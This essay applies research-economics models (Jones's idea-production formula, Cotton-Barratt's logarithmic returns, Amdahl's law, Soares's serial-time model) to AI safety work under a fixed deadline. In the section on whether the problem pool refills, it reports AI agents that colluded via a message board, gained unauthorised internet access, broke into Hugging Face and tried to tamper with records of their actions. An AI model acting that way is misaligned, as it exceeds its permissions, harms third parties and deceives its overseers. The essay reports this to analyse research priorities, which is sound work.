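# Why extra AI safety work yields less when the arrival date of advanced AI is fixed

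## What does it mean for safety work to yield less before a fixed deadline?

AI safety work aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm on a very large scale. Some of it is technical research on how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended, detect when it doesn't, and limit the damage when detection fails. The rest is governance, which covers laws, standards, company rules and international agreements, along with the research behind them. Most of this work helps only if it is ready before the systems it concerns, so it has a deadline, and extra people, money or computing power matter only for what they contribute by then.

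Suppose 500 people do safety work today, the deadline is four years away, and a donor offers to pay for another 500. Doubling the number of people would probably less than double the work finished by the deadline. The original 500 have presumably already picked the most promising problems they could find. Some of the newcomers will run experiments that other teams are already running. Many will need supervisors, who are busy with the people they already have. And if researchers must try a method on one generation of models before they can design the version for the next, adding a second team doesn't make the next generation arrive sooner.

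The *total return* on safety work is everything the field gets ready by the deadline. The *marginal return* is what one more researcher, dollar or computer adds to that total. Returns diminish when the marginal return falls as effort grows, even if the total keeps rising. If the first 500 people produce 100 units of progress and the next 500 produce 40, the second group adds less than the first but still helps. One can also measure the return in risk reduction instead of progress. The two measures can differ, depending on whether a partial solution reduces risk.

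### Why hold the date fixed

The deadline here is the arrival of transformative AI. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on catastrophic risk, describes it as AI capable enough to bring civilisational change. For example, it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursued goals its makers didn't want), or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this point for planning because events would probably disrupt any plan that came to fruition after it.

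Using a single date for every task is a simplification. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that rapid AI progress would bring, argues that some tasks have earlier deadlines. For instance, agreements to share power may be feasible only before AI starts to sharply accelerate research. People could leave other tasks to later AI systems if those systems turn out to be trustworthy.

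The arrival date of advanced AI isn't really fixed. The commentator thezvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that companies or governments could delay transformative AI by limiting the pace of development, and some governance work aims to do this. An added governance researcher might therefore help by getting more ready before the date or by pushing it back. Assuming a fixed date separates these two effects, since an estimate that mixes them tells a funder little about either. If added researchers yield little under that assumption, this is, if anything, a reason to support work that delays the date, not a reason to oppose it.

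Current forecasts of the date differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose, on its own, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and their group, the AI Futures Project, said in August that its forecasts describe progress as fast as is technically feasible. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave 2050 for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile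 professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, with a 25% chance before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. That forecast is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The wording of the question alone can change the answer by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports an AI Impacts survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation will be automated only by 2098.

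It's hard to dismiss either end of this range. The early forecasts rely heavily on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator with unusual access to one company. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its conclusions, so outsiders can't check much of it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. As for the later forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and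 May, before METR's assessment appeared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the past 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting geopolitical events) were among those who had underestimated progress most.

With a spread like this, it makes sense to estimate what extra effort would achieve for each of several dates, treating each date as fixed, and then weight the estimates by how likely the dates are. Ord does this for a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an impact. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

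### Three kinds of limit

The mechanisms that pull down the marginal return differ in what they respond to.

*Depletion* depends on the total effort so far, regardless of whether it took two years or twenty. Researchers tend to solve the easiest and most valuable problems early, so later researchers work on harder or less valuable ones.

*Crowding* depends on the amount of effort per year. The more people work at the same time, the more often they duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. Crowding also includes limits on supervision and funding, because in any one year a field can set research directions for only so many newcomers and find good uses for only so much money. This limit is called the field's absorptive capacity. Waiting at least partly relieves all of these constraints, since people who overlap this year could work in sequence, and this year's student may be able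 to supervise in a few years.

The *serial time* available for a project depends on the calendar. Some steps can't begin until others end, so the project has a minimum duration even with unlimited staff and money. Extra people help with *parallelisable* work, which a team can divide up and do simultaneously, but they don't shorten the wait between one step and the next.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses economists' names for two of these effects, "fishing out" for depletion and "stepping on toes" for crowding. It adds that waiting for experiments that must run in series also slows research. A funder who sees disappointing results from a hiring round would want to slow the next round if the cause is crowding, look for new research directions if it's depletion, and start the slowest projects immediately if it's the wait for serial experiments.

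### A model from the economics of ideas

Economists who study where new technology comes from use a formula that covers depletion and crowding. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for fitting it to data, takes it as the starting point for the study of returns to research. Written for safety, with $K$ for the stock of safety knowledge and $L$ for the number of researchers, it is

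$$\frac{dK}{dt} = a\,L^{\lambda}K^{-\varphi}$$

The left side is the knowledge that the field gains per year, and $a$ is the general productivity of its research. The crowding exponent $\lambda$ governs how yearly output responds to the number of researchers: at $\lambda = 1$ twice the people produce twice the output, and below 1 they produce less than that. The depletion exponent $\varphi$ governs how much past progress slows further progress. (Jones's version has the growth *rate* of knowledge on the left and an exponent $-\beta$ on the right, so $\varphi$ here equals $\beta - 1$.)

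Now let the field start from nothing and keep the same number of researchers for $T$ years. Multiplying both sides by $K^{\varphi}$ and integrating gives

$$K = \left[(1+\varphi)\,a\,L^{\lambda}\,T\right]^{1/(1+\varphi)}$$

so $K$ is proportional to $(L^{\lambda}T)^{1/(1+\varphi)}$. The exponent outside the bracket comes from depletion, and it shrinks the effect of people and of time alike. Crowding sits inside the bracket and touches only the people.

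With the illustrative values $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varphi = 1$, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, $K$ grows as $L^{1/4}T^{1/2}$. Doubling the researchers multiplies $K$ by 1.19. Doubling the time multiplies it by 1.41, the same as quadrupling the researchers. For the field of 500, the next 500 people add 19% of what the original 500 would have produced alone, the 500 after them add 13%, and a further 500 add 10%. Doubling what is ready by the deadline would require 8,000 people, sixteen times the present staff, or four times as much time.

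The example also shows how to separate crowding from depletion. Five hundred people working for four years and 2,000 people working for one year both supply 2,000 person-years, but with these exponents the one-year schedule yields only 71% as much knowledge. Crowding accounts for the entire loss, because at $\lambda = 1$ the two schedules would yield the same amount of knowledge, however severe the depletion.

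For the US economy between 1930 and 2015, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\beta = 2.4$ from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. That makes $\varphi$ 1.4, so doubling the researchers would multiply $K$ by 1.24 and doubling the time would multiply it by 1.33. If one assumes no crowding, $\lambda = 1$, the same data give $\beta = 3.1$, and either doubling multiplies $K$ by 1.25. The effect of doubling the researchers barely changes because it depends on the exponent on $L$, which is $\lambda/(1+\varphi)$, or $\lambda/\beta$. *Estimating Idea Production*, following Bloom and colleagues, calls this ratio the returns to research effort. Historical growth data constrain the ratio much more tightly than its two parts. But how many extra researchers would match an extra year depends on $\lambda$ alone, so comparing people with time requires separate evidence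 on crowding. All of these figures describe productivity across an economy, which is very different from AI safety research, so they suggest little more than what shape the curve might have.

Diminishing returns to adding researchers aren't guaranteed either. The exponent on $L$ is below 1 only if $\lambda < 1 + \varphi$, and $\varphi$ could be negative, in which case earlier discoveries make later ones easier. The growth model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) allows the effect of inherited knowledge on new ideas to have either sign. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varphi = -0.5$, doubling the researchers exactly doubles $K$, because the benefit of building on earlier work cancels the crowding. This might hold for a while in a young field where one good tool makes ten new experiments possible.

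Two simplifying assumptions, that the field starts from nothing and that its staff stays constant, are unrealistic but easy to relax. Suppose the field already has a stock of 10, which the present staff would bring to 11 by the deadline, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varphi = 1$ as before. Doubling the staff brings the stock to 11.39, and doubling the time brings it to 11.92. Twice the staff therefore produces 39% more new work, close to the 41% that crowding alone would allow, because a short stretch of research causes little depletion. If the field starts from nothing but its staff doubles only halfway to the deadline, $K$ rises by a factor of 1.10, compared with 1.19 when the staff doubles at the start.

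The formula also omits minimum durations, which is more serious. It implies that enough people can make up for any shortage of time, since $K$ stays the same if $T$ is halved and $L$ is quadrupled. But Ord's book takes five years, which include planning, finding a publisher, writing, production and then waiting for readers. With a deadline four years away, the book contributes nothing, and hiring three co-authors would probably not change that.

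*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* tries a partial fix in a footnote. It assumes that researchers take up the most parallelisable tasks first, so each addition to the workforce finds less useful work to do in parallel. To represent this, it makes progress grow with the logarithm of the number of researchers, and sets the curve so that a small increase in staff has the same effect as under $\lambda = 0.75$. It then multiplies the number of researchers by ten million, a figure meant to represent AI labour. Leaving depletion aside, the rate of progress rises about thirteenfold, compared with about 180,000-fold under the ordinary formula with $\lambda = 0.75$. Two curves that match for small increases can therefore differ enormously for very large ones, and data from fields that grew slowly won't settle which is right. The logarithm also never completely flattens out, so it doesn't give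 a true minimum duration either.

### Partial progress or a finished solution

So far $K$ has stood for knowledge, but people care about risk. How knowledge affects risk depends on whether unfinished work is worth anything.

Partial progress on safety often still reduces risk. A monitor that catches half of an AI system's harmful actions is better than no monitor, and a reporting law with gaps still produces some reports. In such cases risk falls as knowledge accumulates, so diminishing returns in knowledge lead more or less directly to diminishing returns in safety.

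In other cases, safety work has little value until it fully succeeds, so the marginal return can rise as researchers are added. An agreement to limit AI development may achieve little if one country refuses to sign. A training method may work on every system that people can test safely and then fail on the first system capable of taking over. Suppose success requires 1.3 times the knowledge that the present 500 researchers would produce by the deadline. Under the illustrative exponents, 1,000 researchers would produce 1.19 times as much and fail, while 1,500 would produce 1.32 times as much and succeed. The first 500 additional researchers would not improve safety by themselves. The whole improvement would come with the next 500, even though they would add less knowledge than the first group.

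That example assumes a known threshold, but in AI safety nobody knows where the threshold is. This uncertainty makes the chance of success rise smoothly again. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a hundredfold range, with every doubling inside that range equally likely to contain it, then each doubling of $K$ adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling of staff adds just under 4. Going from 500 to 1,000 people gives the same improvement as going from 1,000 to 2,000, with half as many additional people. So an all-or-nothing problem with an unknown threshold behaves much like a problem on which partial progress counts. The known-threshold example applies when there's good reason to think the field will end up just short, or hopelessly short, of what it needs.

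A different claim with a similar name is that the *outcome* of advanced AI is all-or-nothing: either humanity fails to align AI and permanently loses power, or it succeeds and uses AI to solve its other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this common view and argues against it. Someone who holds it can still value partial progress in research, because half a solution may raise the odds of the good outcome.

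### A steep decline and a low level

"Extra safety work yields less" can mean that the marginal return falls quickly as the field grows, or that it is small to begin with. People confuse the two, but they call for different decisions. Suppose an added person reduces the risk of catastrophe by ten units when a research area has 100 people and by five units when it has 200. In another area, an added person reduces the risk by one unit regardless of the area's size. The return falls steeply in the first area and not at all in the second, yet someone choosing between them when the first has 200 people should clearly join the first. A funder can use the steepness of the decline to estimate how soon to stop, but whether to stop now depends on how the current marginal return compares with whatever else the money or the person could do.

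Ord's observation that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later is about the level of marginal returns. If returns diminish, a person who joins while the field is small contributes more than one who joins after it has grown. He thinks this advantage of early work can outweigh the chance that transformative AI arrives before a slower project produces results.

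In the formula, the exponents determine how steeply returns fall off, while $a$ and $T$ affect only the level of output. With the illustrative exponents, cutting the time from four years to one halves both the output of a field of any size and the contribution of each added researcher. But doubling the staff still multiplies output by 1.19. A near deadline therefore makes extra researchers less productive in this model without making their returns fall off any faster. If returns do fall off faster when time is short, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as projects that can't finish in time at any staffing level, or recruits who spend most of the remaining months learning the job.

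## Do the tractable problems run out?

Suppose a safety team can rank its possible projects by how much each would achieve per person-year of work, and it starts with the best and works down the list. Each project then achieves less per person-year than the one before, even if the researchers remain just as able. Returns fall because the team did the best projects first, and a team that chose projects at random would on average see no decline.

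The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If the tenth project is nearly as good as the first, depletion hardly matters. How fast returns fall depends on how the costs and benefits of projects are distributed, and nobody has a list of these for AI safety. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studies how to set priorities among research problems, has shown that one can derive a rough answer from this uncertainty alone.

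### Logarithmic returns from ignorance

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that people need to solve only once, such as proving a conjecture or designing an economical fusion reactor. He assumes it has a fixed difficulty $D$, so that $D$ person-years of work solve it completely and any less achieves nothing. The model is for cases where people can't guess the order of magnitude of $D$, by which he means roughly that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing it.

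Someone this ignorant has little reason to think that $D$ lies between 100 and 200 person-years rather than between 200 and 400. A simple approximation therefore gives every doubling the same probability, as in the earlier example of an unknown threshold. If $x$ is the lowest plausible difficulty and $y$ the highest, the chance that $z$ person-years will be enough is

$$P(D \le z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

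Suppose a safety problem might need anything from 10 to 10,000 person-years of work, with a third of the probability in each tenfold range (which just misses the 30% criterion). Doubling the work from 100 to 200 person-years raises the chance of success from 33% to 43%. Doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the chance from 67% to 77%, which is the same gain of 10 percentage points for ten times as much extra work.

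The derivative of the formula is $1/(z\ln(y/x))$, so the value of one more person-year is inversely proportional to the total work so far. At 100 person-years, one more adds about 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success, and at 1,000 it adds about 0.014. Ord notes that people commonly assume this inverse relationship when they assess how neglected a problem is. If two problems are equally important and equally uncertain, an extra person-year is worth ten times as much on the one that has had a tenth of the work.

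These chances are judged before any work starts. They change once the field has worked on the problem without finding a solution, provided it would have recognised one. After 100 fruitless person-years, the next 100 have a 15% chance of success. After 1,000, $D$ must be above 1,000, and the next 1,000 have a 30% chance. The return per person-year therefore falls fivefold between those two points, instead of tenfold. This milder decline depends on knowing that the problem has a solution. With even odds at the outset that it's impossible, the chances are 6% and 7.5%, and the return falls eightfold, because the longer people fail, the more likely it is that no solution exists. The milder decline also depends on recognising success, which is doubtful in alignment.

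The logarithm is a default for people who know very little about a problem, and any real knowledge of the problem should replace it. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a repetitive part known to take 1,000 units of work. The task can't succeed with less than 1,000 units, so the first 1,000 have no visible return and the next few hundred may have a large one. Returns to safety work could follow this pattern if, for example, a method is useful only after people have tested it on every major AI system.

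### From one problem to a whole field

A field works on many problems, and the benefits of solving them add up. For this case, Cotton-Barratt assumes that difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten, that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. There are then about as many problems that take 10 to 100 person-years as problems that take 100 to 1,000. Solving either group yields roughly the same benefit, but the harder group takes ten times the work. Each tenfold increase in total effort therefore produces a similar amount of progress, so progress again grows with the logarithm of effort.

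This holds even if the field doesn't know which problems are best. Cotton-Barratt also models a field that spreads its effort equally across all problems, and it still solves the easiest ones first. In his example there are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. The field has solved 16 of them after 200 units of effort and 58 after 1,000. Its marginal return at 1,000 units is about a quarter of what it was at 200; with logarithmic returns it would be a fifth.

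Other assumptions about how opportunities are distributed lead to other curves. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that the funder Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. For GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, it has used a curve on which marginal value is proportional to spending to the power of −0.375. If total spending grows tenfold, the marginal return falls to 10% of its former level on the logarithmic curve and to 42% on the GiveWell curve. Choosing the wrong curve for AI safety could therefore misstate the marginal return after such an increase by a factor of about four.

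Returns in a young field may fall more slowly than the logarithm implies. In a companion essay that compares the theory with data, Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than logarithmic near the start of a field and lower near its end. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of all contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. Under a square root, doubling the total effort lowers the marginal return by 29%, whereas under a logarithm it halves the return. AI safety is young, so the square root may be the better guess, though Cotton-Barratt doubts how well a count of contributors tracks progress.

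### How a deadline shortens the list

So far, the list of projects hasn't depended on how much time is left. But many projects have a minimum duration, and those that can't finish before the deadline effectively drop off the list. The six invented projects below each take 20 person-years.

| Project | Value per person-year | Shortest possible duration |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a training method through several generations of models | 10 | 5 years |
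| Build a monitor for harmful actions | 8 | 1 year |
| Negotiate an international testing standard | 6 | 4 years |
| Search current systems for security failures | 4 | 1 year |
| Replicate recent safety experiments | 2 | 1 year |
| Write up known failures for developers | 1 | 6 months |

With ten years left, six people can supply 60 person-years. They complete the three best projects, worth 480 units in total, and any additional work goes to the security search at 4 units per person-year. With two years left, supplying the same 60 person-years takes 30 people. They don't have time to finish the training study or the testing standard, so they build the monitor, search for security failures and replicate experiments, which yields 280 units in total. Any additional work goes to the write-up at 1 unit per person-year. The shorter schedule produces 42% less from the same labour, and additional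 work yields a quarter as much, even though no one slows anyone else down.

If the team instead stays at six people, it supplies only 12 person-years in two years. All of them go to the monitor, where each yields 8 units. That marginal return is twice what it would be after ten years of work, because the team hasn't had time to use up the good projects. So a near deadline doesn't by itself make depletion worse, but the shortened list of projects does hurt a field that tries to make up for lost time by hiring.

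How much a deadline lowers returns depends on which projects it rules out. If it rules out half of the projects at every level of quality, the field gets down to projects of any given quality after half as much work. Under logarithmic returns, this halves the marginal return at every size of field, and each doubling of effort still halves it again. On a short list like the one in the table, the decline also becomes steeper. Returns fall from 10 units to 8, 6 and 4 with ten years left, and from 8 to 4, 2 and 1 with two years left. The example overstates the loss in one respect, because it counts unfinished projects as worthless. A study of a training method that was planned to cover five generations of models would probably teach people something after two.

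### Evidence from science at large

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known attempt to measure depletion. It divides the growth rate of a field or economy by its effective number of researchers and tracks this ratio over decades. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers when the paper was written as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold.

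They measure the speed of the decline with an exponent, $\beta$, which governs how much harder further percentage growth becomes as technology improves. At $\beta = 3.1$, the value behind the economy-wide example in the previous section, each further percentage point of growth takes about 8.6 times as many researchers once an economy's productivity has doubled. The estimate depends on how researchers are counted. The 2017 paper estimates 3.4 for the US economy, while the same team's *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) gives 2.5 and 2.6 when research spending is converted into researchers using other measures of wages.

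All of these estimates assume no crowding. If crowding is moderate, with an exponent $\lambda$ of 0.75, $\beta$ is about a quarter lower. Crowding then accounts for a factor of about 2.2 in the 41-fold fall, leaving a factor of about 19 for depletion and anything else that slowed growth.

The choice of unit matters more. For chip density, Bloom and colleagues estimate $\beta$ at only 0.2, so each doubling raises the number of researchers needed for the next by about 15%. But each doubling adds twice as many transistors to a chip as the one before. Chip research has therefore become much harder when progress is measured in percentage growth, but far easier when it is measured in transistors added per researcher. AI safety has no agreed unit, so it's hard to say which measure is the right analogy. Percentages seem appropriate if the aim is to keep halving the remaining risk, while a plain count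 is closer if the aim is to fix a set of separate faults.

Economists also dispute whether the economic data show anything about ideas. Bloom and colleagues infer the output of ideas from growth, but growth can slow for other reasons, such as regulation or changes in market structure. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used patents as a more direct measure. They linked the patents of all US firms with employees to research spending and found that patents per research dollar rose from 1977 to 2017. The increases were similar when they counted only breakthrough patents or weighted patents by citations. The link between a firm's patents and its later productivity growth didn't weaken either, which makes it less likely that firms were just patenting more trivial ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some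 ideas, and that the ideas that matter most for growth could be among those not patented.

This seriously challenges the claim that ideas have become harder to find over time, but it doesn't show that extra effort brings constant returns. Fort and colleagues estimate that when a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of their period and by about 4.8% at the end. These estimates aren't causal, but in both cases patents rose by a smaller percentage than spending. For a funder with a fixed deadline, these diminishing returns matter more than whether ideas have become harder to find over time.

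In medical research, too, the decline has not been steady. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues measured the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each publication of a clinical trial. The figure rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years in 1985 to just over one in 2006. They suggest that in some areas new ideas may get easier to find before they get harder to find. According to their appendix, new drug approvals per researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered enough that the overall fall by 2014 was only fivefold. Ideas therefore tend to get harder to find over the long run, but exceptions can last a decade. Advanced AI may be less than a decade away, so an exception in AI safety could last the whole time until it arrives.

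### Sparse autoencoders: depletion or a failed bet?

There is much less evidence from within AI safety, and no data series comparable to the one for chip density. The evidence consists mainly of cases in which researchers abandoned a direction. The clearest recent case is sparse autoencoders.

An AI model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would correspond to a concept people can understand, and by 2025 they had put a great deal of effort into the technique. That year Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally, tested whether it helped with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including those disguised by tricks that hadn't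 appeared in the training examples.

The team compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property directly from the model's activity. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector built on a single dictionary entry couldn't fit its own training examples. One built on about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar tricks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on the technique and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

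Other studies have had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match several autoencoder results that had at first looked promising. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, an informal account of the same project, describes how the apparent gains disappeared each time the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. Two of the paper's five researchers also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results aren't fully independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, despite accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

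If this were depletion, the technique should have yielded valuable results early on and steadily poorer ones later. These studies suggest instead that much of the expected value never existed, and that researchers noticed only when they compared the technique with simpler alternatives. That makes it mostly a failed bet. Smith and colleagues' advice that future work focus much less on improving the standard trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction may be a slight sign of depletion, but even there the main problem seems to be that better scores didn't make the technique as useful as people wanted. The same team credits a fairly small design change with substantial progress on two known flaws, which would be surprising if the technique had run out of improvements.

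The episode may even count as evidence that easy projects remained. The team was surprised at how well linear probes worked, and expected that developers could already use them in many ways to monitor advanced models with little compute. It also had other directions to pursue, including comparing models with each other and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. We wouldn't expect a field that had used up its best ideas to find an easy, effective method while testing a more demanding one.

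Failed bets do affect the returns to extra people. The ranked list at the start of this section assumed that the team knew what each project was worth. In practice researchers guess, and some projects near the top belong much lower. Someone who joins a fashionable direction just before it fails adds very little, however many good problems remain elsewhere. The remedy is to test each direction early against a simple alternative, which helps whatever the size of the field.

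### Does the pool refill?

An obvious objection is that the list of problems isn't fixed. Cotton-Barratt raises this against his own model, in which a field works on all its problems at once and effort becomes more concentrated as problems get solved. He observes that in real fields, more work often increases the number of questions people are addressing.

Another reason AI supplies new problems is that the systems keep changing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. In 2023 the best systems could complete only AI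 research tasks that take an expert seconds, so nobody could have studied this kind of failure in a working system. The paper also reports that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. So, at least over the past three years, new models have clearly added to the list of problems.

But a longer list isn't necessarily good news. Suppose a new generation of models brings ten serious failures and the field fixes four of them. The next researcher to join has better projects to choose from than before, but the world is less safe. New failures like these support the case for adding people, and they also raise $D$ in the model of a single problem with difficulty $D$, so the field needs more work to succeed.

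Some new tractable problems come from new models, which arrive on the AI companies' schedule, so a larger safety field doesn't get them sooner. Others come from earlier safety discoveries, and here extra researchers open up new problems faster as well as solving existing ones faster, which is what can cancel depletion. For example, a reliable way to build deceptive models for study would let researchers test every method for detecting deception on them.

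Bloom and colleagues tested whether discoveries have opened new areas fast enough to offset depletion in old ones across the US economy. If new technologies such as electricity, semiconductors and gene editing kept research as a whole equally productive, even as older ones like steam power ran into diminishing returns, a constant number of researchers could sustain constant growth. Growth has been stable or declining while the number of researchers rose enormously, so new areas haven't made up for the decline within old ones. The patent evidence weakens this conclusion somewhat, since it suggests that growth may have slowed for reasons other than a shortage of ideas.

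Research on AI itself looks more favourable. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, which imply that progress has grown about 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast, in percentage terms, as research effort. The corresponding figure for the US economy, at $\beta = 3.1$ and without crowding, is about 0.3. So a young, fast-moving field closely related to AI safety seems to have been depleted much less than the economy as a whole. Chan and colleagues warn that the data are limited and the models simplified. The estimates also have the same problem as the chip estimates, because they measure percentage gains in performance or efficiency, and a system that is twice as efficient isn't comparable to one that is twice as safe.

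Refilling seems likely to keep AI safety from running out of worthwhile problems in the next few years, but the thousandth researcher may still not find a project as good as the hundredth did. A fixed deadline also limits how much refilling can help. A failure first observed five years before the deadline can lead to any project that takes less than five years, but one that first appears in the last generation of models, six months before the deadline, adds only projects that people can finish in six months, even if it's the most important failure anyone has found.

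## Which steps must happen one after another?

To see where a project's minimum duration comes from, suppose a team wants an AI company to adopt a new way of supervising its models. The team needs six months to build the method and four months to recruit people who can judge the results, and it can do both at once. It wants to test the method on the company's next model, which comes out in nine months. Testing then takes three months, revising the method takes two, and the company needs another four to put it into use.

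Planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the *critical path*. Here it starts with the wait for the model and takes 9 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 18 months. With more engineers, the team could build the method in three months instead of six, but the project would still take 18 because the method would sit unused until the model came out. If the company put the method into use in two months instead of four, the project would take 16. If the model came out four months sooner, the project would be only three months shorter, because building the method would then take longer than waiting for the model. Extra effort therefore shortens a project only if it goes to a step on the critical path, and only until another chain becomes the longest.

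### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made an argument about adding processors to a computer that applies just as well to adding people to a project. Let $s$ be the share of the work that must happen in sequence, and let $N$ workers split the rest evenly. Compared with one worker, they finish the job faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

Suppose a job would take one person 100 months. A tenth of it is serial, meaning its steps must happen one after another, and the rest can be divided evenly among any number of people. Ten people need 19 months, 10 for the serial part and 9 for the rest. A hundred people need 10.9 months and a thousand need 10.09. Going from 10 people to 100 saves about eight months, while adding another 900 saves less than one. The job always takes more than 10 months, however many people work on it, so they can never finish it ten times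 as fast as one person. Returns fall this steeply even without crowding or depletion.

If the same job is due in 12 months, 45 people can finish it. An 11-month deadline requires 90 people, and a 10.5-month deadline requires 180. The necessary workforce doubles each time the time left after the 10-month serial part halves, and at 10 months no workforce is large enough. The formula from the economics of ideas has no such limit.

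TheFRACTION of work that must be done serially can change, though. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. But an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time. Safety researchers save time in a similar way when they build a deceptive model on purpose instead of waiting for one to appear by accident.

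Trammell thinks tools for dividing up research have historically improved fast enough that a shortage of people and equipment usually held research back more than Amdahl's limit did. That's some reason to expect a field that grows gradually to stay clear of Amdahl's limit, but less reason to expect this of a field that tries to grow tenfold in a year.

### A toy model with a cliff

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its work on alignment theory, argued in 2022 that serial time is the scarce resource in alignment research. In his toy model, aligning an AI of roughly human ability takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them all at once. That could mean 180 people working for five years or, more realistically, 1,800 people working for ten years, with 10% of them doing the job correctly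 half of the time. The other 100 person-years form four pieces that take 25 years each, and extra people can't shorten any of them.

A tenth of the work is serial, as in the earlier example, but here the four long pieces can be done at the same time, so the minimum duration is 25 years. If each had to wait for the one before, the minimum would be 100 years, even though the amount of serial work would be the same. Amdahl's formula treats all serial work as a single chain, so anyone who applies it to a whole field needs to know how many separate chains there are.

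Forty people are enough if the deadline is 26 years away. Four of them take one long piece each and the other 36 complete five shorter pieces each, so all the work takes 25 years. A 41st person would be useful only as a backup. If the deadline were 24 years away, even 40,000 people would fail, because each of the four long pieces would still need another year.

Soares used the model to argue against a common defence of research that makes AI both safer and more capable, which is that it helps safety more than it speeds up AI. If such research brought the arrival of AI forward from 26 years away to 24, he argued, the effort would fail even if the research also completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work. He gave the same answer to people who expect many more researchers to want to work on alignment once dangerous systems exist. They may be right, but he expected only a handful of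 years to remain by then, and a large field can't do 25 years of serial thinking in five.

This conclusion depends on success being all-or-nothing. When AI arrives after 24 years, a large enough field has completed all 900 divisible person-years and 96 of the 100 serial ones. If risk fell in proportion to the work completed, losing two years would reduce the benefit by 0.4%, and the trade that Soares rejects would be excellent for a field that was behind on its divisible work. Assuming proportional benefit probably overstates the value of unfinished theory, since 24 years of a 25-year effort might produce nothing anyone could use. But it better describes monitoring, security and many laws.

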